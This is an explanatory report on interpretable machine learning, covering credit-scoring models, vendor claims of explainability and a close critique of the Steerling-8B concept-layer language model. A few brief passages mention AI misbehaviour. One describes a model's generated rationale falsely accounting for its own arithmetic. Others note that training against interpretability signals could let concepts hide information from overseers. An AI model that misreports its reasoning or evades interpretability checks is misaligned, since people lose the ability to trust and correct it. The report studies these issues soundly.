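Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. For example, one rule list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

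The longer list also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype each factor 1 percent of the time, independently, about 73 percent of forms with 130 factors will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

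The best-known public test was the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO ran with Google and several universities, according to the trade publication insideARM. Contestants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain it. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* recounts that one team ignored this and submitted a model that needed no separate explanation.

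Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe that entry. The data covered about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant, and the task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. The team sorted the facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small model for each group estimates the risk from those facts alone, and a final step combines the estimates:

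$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, r_k\Big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the risk estimated from group $k$, $w_k$ is the group's weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the curve from 0 to 1. The model has the form of a small neural network, except that each fact feeds only one group and no weight $w_k$ can be negative.

Chen and colleagues also made sure that raising certain inputs could move the risk in only one direction. Suppose an average account age below 72 months adds 0.3 points of risk, an age below 48 months adds a further 0.8, and an age below 24 months a further 0.5. An applicant at 60 months gets 0.3 points, one at 40 months gets 1.1, and one at 20 months gets 1.6. Training can change the size of these steps but can't make any of them negative, so a higher average account age never raises an applicant's risk.

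A lender can read the reasons for a prediction directly from this model. For one sample applicant with an estimated default risk of 95.2 percent, late payments contributed 1.973 points and length of credit history contributed 1.947. The largest items within those groups included an average account age of 48 months or less. The lender can also see that the two contributions are too close for their order to mean much.

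The factor with the largest contribution isn't always the best one to fix. If a group's estimate is already near 1, correcting one of several faults barely lowers it. But a lender with the whole model can calculate how much each correction would lower the estimate for each applicant.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a fuller account of the same model, compares it with others, including neural networks of up to eight layers. The model scored around 0.80 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The other models did about as well when given the facts in the same stepped form. An even simpler model, which used a few yes-or-no rules, ranked applicants less well.

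The Duke University team won a special award for the model. In its announcement, FICO concluded that the winning teams had shown complex algorithms "can also be explainable". Rudin, who was on the Duke team, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the complexity had been unnecessary. The accuracy results support Rudin, at least for this dataset.

Banks can also constrain an ordinary neural network. In an example in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), experts expected six of ten variables to affect the risk of default in only one direction. The network was penalised during training for violating this, then checked, and the penalty was raised until the violations stopped. Without such a constraint, a lender might have to tell an applicant that their credit history was too long.

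Newer evidence is less favourable to the "little cost" premise. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are much harder to read than a single tree but much more accurate. However, additive models such as the Duke model remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones.

*TabTune* (2025) reports that large networks pretrained on many tables now beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy. However, boosted trees may still be preferable for a large, well-labelled dataset on a single subject, which is what a big lender has.

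There is no general figure for how much performance a lender loses by using an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 such models, notes that there is still little guidance on how they perform relative to one another. Each lender should measure the loss on its own applications.

### Why text is different

Chen and colleagues explain why so many methods did equally well on FICO's data. Each of the 23 facts already meant something, so the algorithm didn't have to construct a useful representation of the applicant. (One of them was an "external risk estimate", which sounds like the output of another scoring system. If so, some of the reasoning that an applicant might want to see took place outside the model.)

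A language model receives tokens, and most of its work is building a representation from them. The token "late" may refer to a payment, a train or a dead relative. Requiring the token to push a loan score in only one direction also makes no sense, because "never late" and "always late" should have opposite effects. The constraints that make a credit model readable therefore can't be applied until something has turned the text into facts.

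Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to understand. This is plausible for loans, where very different algorithms produce similar results. For open-ended text, nobody has yet found a small, readable model that performs nearly as well as the large ones, so there is little reason to assume that one exists. Rudin also stated that no high-stakes application had yet required a black box, but that was in 2018, before lenders could use a chatbot to assess a covering letter.

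Work on images suggests that a complex system can stay partly explainable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons it displays are part of the computation. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was adapted from. But the network also had to learn how to measure similarity, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing why it rated them as similar.

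### What vendors mean by "explainable"

Vendors use the word for at least five different things.

**Simple or constrained models.** The credit bureau Equifax offers lenders NeuroDecision, which *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* lists as a commercial explainable-AI technology. Equifax also received a patent in April 2024 on recurrent neural networks with one-directional constraints, which *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) cites. A constrained model can show how an applicant's data led to a score, but not why that data predicts default. Equifax keeps its method and model secret, so outsiders can't confirm how well NeuroDecision does this.

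**Explanations built into a language model.** Guide Labs claims that Steerling-8B has explanations built in. The French company Craft AI describes a related "glass box" approach in *AI and Explainability*. The approach is supposed to make a model confirm concepts that people understand. Craft AI gives the example of a self-driving car's model that had confused accelerating with overtaking. Such a design can show which named concepts contributed to an output, but a buyer still has to find out whether the names are accurate and how much of the computation bypasses the concepts.

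Some vendors offer tools for examining existing models. IBM sells watsonx.governance for overseeing generative models. It claims that governance tools give more insight into how a model operates through monitoring, alerts, health scores and audit trails, but concedes that governance "might not make a black box transparent". An audit trail can show which version of a model refused an applicant and what data it received, but not why it refused. Goodfire's tools examine the model's neurons, which comes closer to explaining the mechanism.

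**Citations.** Enterprise AI World's *Tackling Explainability and Interpretability in Language Models* recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so the answer can cite them. Ai2's OLMoTrace instead cites training documents that match the answer. Citations help readers check whether a statement is true, which is often what they most want. In a loan decision, a citation could show which bank statement recorded the missed payments, but not how much they affected the decision.

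**Generated rationales.** OpenAI's o1 showed users an account of the steps it took. IBM describes this as the model's own explanation of its activity, not a direct look inside. Jorge Silva of the software company SAS made a stronger claim, telling Enterprise AI World that reasoning models provide the steps they took, which people can then replicate. Replicating the steps shows that the answer follows from them, but it doesn't show that the model took them, since people could also replicate the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1.

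Scott Stephenson, the head of the speech-recognition company Deepgram, questions how much explainability matters, arguing that people need fewer explanations from a model that makes fewer mistakes. That is reasonable where mistakes are discovered. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count its wrongful refusals, and an explanation may be the only way for anyone to discover one.

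### What should a buyer ask?

A buyer should first ask exactly what the product explains, since "explainable" might refer to one decision, the whole model or the source of a quotation. The vendor should be able to answer with an example from the buyer's own files.

Explanations also differ in whether the system uses them to compute its output. In the Duke model, changing the points for late payments changes the score, but editing a rationale that a chatbot wrote after its answer doesn't change that answer.

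The most useful test is whether the explanation predicts the effect of changes. A buyer could alter 200 old applications, ask the vendor to predict the new results from the explanations alone, and then run the system on them. The vendor's score needs to beat the score from always predicting "no change." If 170 of the alterations don't affect the decision, always predicting "no change" is right 85 percent of the time, so a vendor who also scores 85 percent hasn't shown that the explanations help predict the results.

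The buyer should also ask how much of the score the vendor's listed factors leave unexplained. Factors that account for 90 percent of the score on average could still account for very little of an unusual applicant's score, and unusual applicants may be the most likely to complain.

| Product type | What it explains | Part of the computation? | Predicts the effect of changes? | What is left over |
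|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | How listed facts produce a score | Yes | Yes, if the buyer has the whole model | Why the facts predict default |
| Explanation built into a language model | The parts with labels | Yes, for those parts | Needs testing | Everything without a label |
| Tool that reads an existing model | Records, or some internal parts | No | Depends on the tool | Usually most of the model |
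| Citation | A possible source for a statement | The cited text may be, if it was in the prompt | Rarely | How the model used the source |
| Generated rationale | An argument for the answer | Possibly, if written before the answer | Not reliably | Whatever the model didn't write down |

Finally, someone other than the vendor should have checked the answers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that one decision usually allows so many explanations that a provider with something to hide can choose one that nobody can contest. The checker should therefore pick the test cases and be able to run the system. The company DivePlane claimed its models were not black boxes, but Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that it had released neither code nor a demonstration, so a buyer had no way to test the claim.

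### A short list of rules is hard to sell

Lenders and courts still buy complicated models, even though simple ones do so well on tables. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says the problem is commercial. According to him, nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head, but a black box that produces results as if by magic sells well.

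People who build interpretable models also see commercial drawbacks to them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that releasing one is usually undesirable for a business, and Rudin sees no obvious way to charge for three rules that match COMPAS. Gaurav Rao, the head of the explainable-AI company Howso, told Glover that a provider may gain a commercial advantage from a model that is "more black box" because it protects the provider's secrets.

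A vendor that sells explanations for a black box avoids this problem, since it can keep the model secret and charge for both the model and the explanations. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) go further in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, arguing that one function of explainable AI as a field is to absorb criticism and make AI easier to accept. That is a reason to test an explanation before paying for it, though it doesn't make any particular explanation false.

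Kayser-Bril suggests that legislators could require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes. Rudin had proposed the same rule for certain high-stakes decisions, along with a weaker one that would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Under the weaker rule, a vendor would have little reason to build a good alternative, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage careless attempts.

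A lender doesn't have to wait for either law. It could give an independent statistician 10,000 past loans with known outcomes and ask for the most accurate model a person can read. If the vendor's black box correctly predicts only 50 more of those loans than the readable model does, the lender can decide whether that gain justifies sending letters it can't fully explain.

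## Can a language model be trained to be explainable?

If a lender has a language model extract three facts from a file and feeds only those to a formula, nothing else in the file can affect the decision. A concept bottleneck model puts this kind of bottleneck inside a single network. One part estimates how strongly each of a list of named concepts is present, and a second, simpler part computes the answer from those estimates. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification, or sorting inputs into categories.

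Guide Labs has extended it to general text with Steerling-8B, a model with 8.4 billion parameters. According to the company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. The full account that Madsen and colleagues have since published, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

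### A library of 33,732 concepts

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs built one automatically. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, mostly 150 to 250 tokens long, and had a language model tag each one. A passage about characters fishing in a Pokémon cartoon got tags such as "anime", "storytelling" and "lure use". This produced about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model gave each group a name and a one-sentence description. The final library has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe the tone of the writing.

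A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts, then labelled the whole training set of about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are rough. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), a judging model gave the concepts that the smaller model assigned to new passages an average score of 2.94, just below "moderately present". Each label also covers a whole passage, so it doesn't show which words express the concept.

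### The layer before the output

Steerling is a diffusion language model, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it predicts with the most confidence, and repeats until the block is full. Guide Labs trained it to do this by hiding tokens for it to restore, which also makes hiding a word a valid test.

The concept layer comes after the 32 layers of the main network. In an ordinary model, the final list of numbers for a token, $h$, goes straight to the step that computes the logits. Steerling first rewrites it as a sum:

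$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ combines the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ combines 101,196 further concepts that the model finds during training, without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Each concept has its own direction, and the layer adds up the directions in proportion to how active the concepts are. The logit of a possible output token $y$ then splits in the same way:

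$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The activation of named concept $i$ is $k_i$, its direction is $K_i$, and $W_y$ holds the model's parameters for token $y$.

Suppose the word "match" has a logit of 4.0. The concept "sports" has an activation of 0.7 and would add 3.0 at full strength, so it contributes 2.1. The concept "law" has an activation of 0.2 and would add 2.0 at full strength, so it contributes 0.4. Together, the named concepts account for 2.5 of the 4.0, or 62.5 percent, and the other 1.5 is unexplained. Deleting "sports" should leave a logit of 1.9.

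The effect on the output still depends on the other words' logits. If "sports" adds 2.1 to the logits of both "match" and "game", deleting it doesn't change the odds between them.

Guide Labs trained the concept layer and the main network together. Each label covers a whole passage, so training combines the model's predictions for individual tokens and compares the result with the label. If the model gives "sports" a probability of 0.5 at one token, 0.2 at another and 0 at a third, the probability that "sports" appears at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Other training goals push the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without repeating what they cover. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

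### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions, including the two tests of faithfulness, agreement and validity.

| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model uses the concept to compute its output | "Sports" adds 2.1 to the logit |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change | Deleting "sports" leaves 1.9 |
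| Validity | Training prepared the model for the change | The new activation of "sports" is within the range seen in training |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the concept | "Sports" stands for sports and nothing else |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a large enough share of the output, and the developer reports the rest | Named concepts cover 62.5 percent |

The concept layer meets the first two conditions by design, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the remainder is defined as everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original list. You could subtract a few random directions from Kimi K3's final list, call what is left the remainder, and get an equally exact sum. The layer is also not much of a bottleneck, since it lets through everything the main network has computed.

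Steerling is distinctive because its training discouraged it from relying on the remainder. Guide Labs randomly switched off parts of the remainder during training. Much of the time, it also replaced the model's predicted concepts with the annotated ones, which made it harder for a concept to carry unrelated information. The success of this approach depends mostly on coverage and label accuracy.

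Steerling's method for crediting words in the prompt only partly meets the validity condition. It uses integrated gradients, which evaluate the model at steps between a blank and the actual word. Training prepared the model for the blank and the word, but not for the steps in between. Replacing the word with a blank in one step would avoid this problem.

The links to training data are weaker evidence because they show only similarity. Madsen and colleagues say the similarity should reflect Steerling's own representation of the text. But a different model produced the stored representations of the training passages, so a small network has to translate Steerling's representations into the same form.

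### How much do the concepts cover?

Concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6 percent of Steerling's output before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 89.3 percent afterwards. Suppose that in the "match" example, 1.1 of the unexplained 1.5 came from unnamed concepts. Coverage by Guide Labs' measure would then be 3.6 out of 4.0, or 90 percent, but named concepts would account for only 62.5 percent. Madsen and colleagues do not report the share covered by named concepts alone.

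The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

If named concepts contribute +6, unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +3, the logit is again 4.0. Coverage is 11 out of 14, or 79 percent. But the named and unnamed concepts largely cancel each other out, so the logit would be only 1 without the remainder.

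Guide Labs could have reached 100 percent coverage by removing the remainder. When it tried this on a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell from about 36 to 31 percent, and the company kept the remainder.

### Are the labels accurate?

A language model can give a confident name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs had people check the library. Nine participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. They judged 55 percent of the lists to describe a recognisable concept, 27 percent to be borderline and 17 percent incoherent.

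In a second stage, eight people rated possible names for the same kind of list without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names taken from nearby but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower. This is good evidence that the naming method works, but the second stage covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1 percent of the library.

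The participants were also rating names for text rather than for anything inside Steerling. To check the model itself, Madsen and colleagues looked at which tokens each concept promotes most strongly and had a language model judge whether they matched the label. For a concept about academic publishers, "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would all match. The average score before instruction tuning was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means that most of them fit.

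A label can fit well and still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Deleting the concept would change the logit by exactly the predicted amount, so it would pass the agreement test. But a lender that saw only "sports" in an explanation wouldn't learn that gender had affected the decision.

Changing a concept in Steerling's final layer changes the logits. This makes one objection in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* too strong, namely that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. But training a model to produce the signals that people will use to check it is still risky. Anthropic avoided using its deception features in training, and Guide Labs has to rule out that its concepts carry hidden information.

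### The cost in performance

On average, Steerling scores lower on standard benchmarks than most models of similar size, though Guide Labs trained it with less computing power.

| Model | Average before instruction tuning | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
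| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | Not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The two columns use different sets of benchmarks. Before instruction tuning, Steerling scored about 11 percent below the average of the other six models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Guide Labs rounds this to 10 percent and calls the model competitive, which is fair. But the gap was about 26 percent after instruction tuning, which produces the version people would use as a chatbot. The comparison models are also old and small by late-2026 standards.

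These scores can't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. Part of the difference may come from a mistake in Steerling's training schedule, which eventually hid most of the text from the model and lowered its scores on some knowledge tests. Training on another 150 billion tokens reversed much of that decline.

A better test compares the same network with and without the concept layer, as Madsen and colleagues did for left-to-right and diffusion models of several sizes. They report a small penalty that stayed fixed over three orders of magnitude of compute. But the matched comparison covers a narrower range. The models without the layer used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 17-fold range, and those with it used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, a 31-fold range. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 760 times as many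 as the largest model without the layer, and Guide Labs did not train a version of Steerling without it.

Within the tested range, the concept layer seemed to raise the loss less as compute increased. Ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 15 percent with the layer and 11 to 13 percent without it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden on the smallest models, where the concept layer held 89 percent of the parameters, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling. Their best formula used the smaller models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

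With the same library, the layer would add roughly half a billion parameters to a much larger model such as Kimi K3, or 0.02 percent of K3's total. But a model with broader knowledge might need a larger library, and Guide Labs hopes eventually to have millions of concepts. A layer with a hundred times as many named concepts would need about 48 billion parameters, nearly half as many as K3 uses for each token.

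### Do larger models become easier to interpret?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four of the company's interpretability measures improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting the annotated concepts and at keeping named and unnamed concepts separate. With more training data, the concepts matched their labels more closely. If these trends continue at larger sizes, they would be evidence against Sarkar's worry that explanations must omit more as models grow.

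| Measure | Better if | Main training | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Coverage by all concepts | Higher | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concepts and labels (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The error of 0.002 does not show that Steerling detects concepts reliably. Nearly all of the concepts are absent from a given passage, so almost any method would score well on this measure. If a passage contained 8 of the 33,732 concepts, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an error of about 0.0022. The measure may still be useful for comparing models.

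The overlap nearly doubled during instruction tuning, and Madsen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the concepts in a user's request and the reply may differ more than those in neighbouring passages of ordinary text.

Guide Labs also says that the overlap was lower than predicted from its smaller models. The overlap was 1.55 before instruction tuning, and the company's simpler formula, which uses only total compute, predicted 2.16. But its more detailed formula, which treats model size and data separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the result was worse than expected.

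Guide Labs chose these measures, and three of them closely follow goals it used in training. It also has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform built on Steerling as the first inherently interpretable AI platform. None of the four measures tests whether an explanation helps a person predict the model's behaviour or dispute a decision.

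### Changing the output through concepts

After the main training run, changing Steerling's concepts was a poor way to control it, though it should work well if the model relies on them. Guide Labs steers the model towards a topic by adding the concept's direction to the lists inside the main network, but the network had not been trained with such changes. Roughly a third of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the company steered towards them. Knowing the exact sum in the final layer was not enough to predict how the earlier layers would respond.

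Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual words. In a test of 72 concepts, the steered text scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality, each out of 2. When the earlier version was given a description of the concept in an ordinary prompt, its text scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering made the concept more prominent but the writing worse.

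Independent tests are hard to find. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Steerling's medical mistakes by editing its concepts. Given descriptions of patients, Steerling recognised 47 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed 85. At the best setting, editing the 20 most relevant concepts corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the two kinds of edit was not statistically significant.

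The edits performed poorly, but this result is weaker evidence about the concept layer than it seems. Across all 400 cases, Steerling flagged 35 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. It may have had little medical judgement for the edits to correct. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B as a model without instruction tuning, and Basu and colleagues probably tested that version.

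They suggest that the edits failed partly because 99.92 percent of the concept activations were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, that leaves about 27 above that level, close to the 32 that Steerling is designed to use. Repeating the experiment with the instruction-tuned version, on a task it can do, would be more informative.

### The network before the concept layer

Even a perfect concept layer explains only the last step of a model's computation. Suppose a lender uses Steerling and learns that the concept "debt" added 2.1 to the logit of "refuse". The applicant still doesn't know why "debt" was active. The cause might have been the two missed payments, or a sentence in the covering letter about helping a brother with his mortgage. The 32 layers of the main network determine which concepts are active, and they are as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

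The concepts in the library are also mostly topics, while a refusal letter has to give facts about the applicant. The lender would still have to test the effect of missed payments by changing their number and running the model again, as with an ordinary language model. Steerling could help the lender decide what to test, particularly if an unexpected concept such as "immigration" made a large contribution.

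Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A complete explanation of even the last step can be long, since 160 concepts for each of 500 tokens would give 80,000 contributions. Steerling shortens the list by adding up the contributions over a passage and showing the largest ones.

The other large gap is size. A trillion-parameter model would be about 119 times as large as Steerling, and K3 is more than 330 times as large. Guide Labs believes its results show that a leading model could be built this way, but nobody has yet tested the cost at that scale. Getting the full benefit in an existing model would require retraining it from scratch. Madsen and colleagues say the method can also be applied in later training, with weaker guarantees.

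### Simpler connections

Other designs make different parts of a language model readable. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, which builds each prediction from a small mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. This lets it find relevant training examples about 500 times faster than influence functions. A user could see which examples a prediction resembles, though not necessarily what those examples have in common. PRISM is much smaller than Steerling.

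OpenAI has tried to make a model's internal steps easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their parameters forced to zero. A neuron with 4,096 inputs would normally have a parameter for each one. If all but five of the parameters are zero, a person can trace the five inputs that affect the neuron. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model relied on it.

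The comparison is between models that predict equally well, so it doesn't show how much extra computation the sparse models needed to reach that quality. In principle, though, this approach could show how the text of an application activated "debt", which Steerling leaves unexplained, as well as how "debt" then affected the output.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single parameters. Parameters that are zero are easy to explain because they do nothing, but a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters also had explanations that passed the paper's tests. The same was not true of an ordinary model used for comparison, which had only 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Steerling.

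OpenAI has also connected sparse models to existing ordinary ones by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal lists of numbers, so that a computation can pass through some layers of each. If this worked for a model like K3, researchers could study a sparse counterpart without replacing K3. As with Anthropic's replacement models, they would have to check that the counterpart reached its answers by the same steps as K3.
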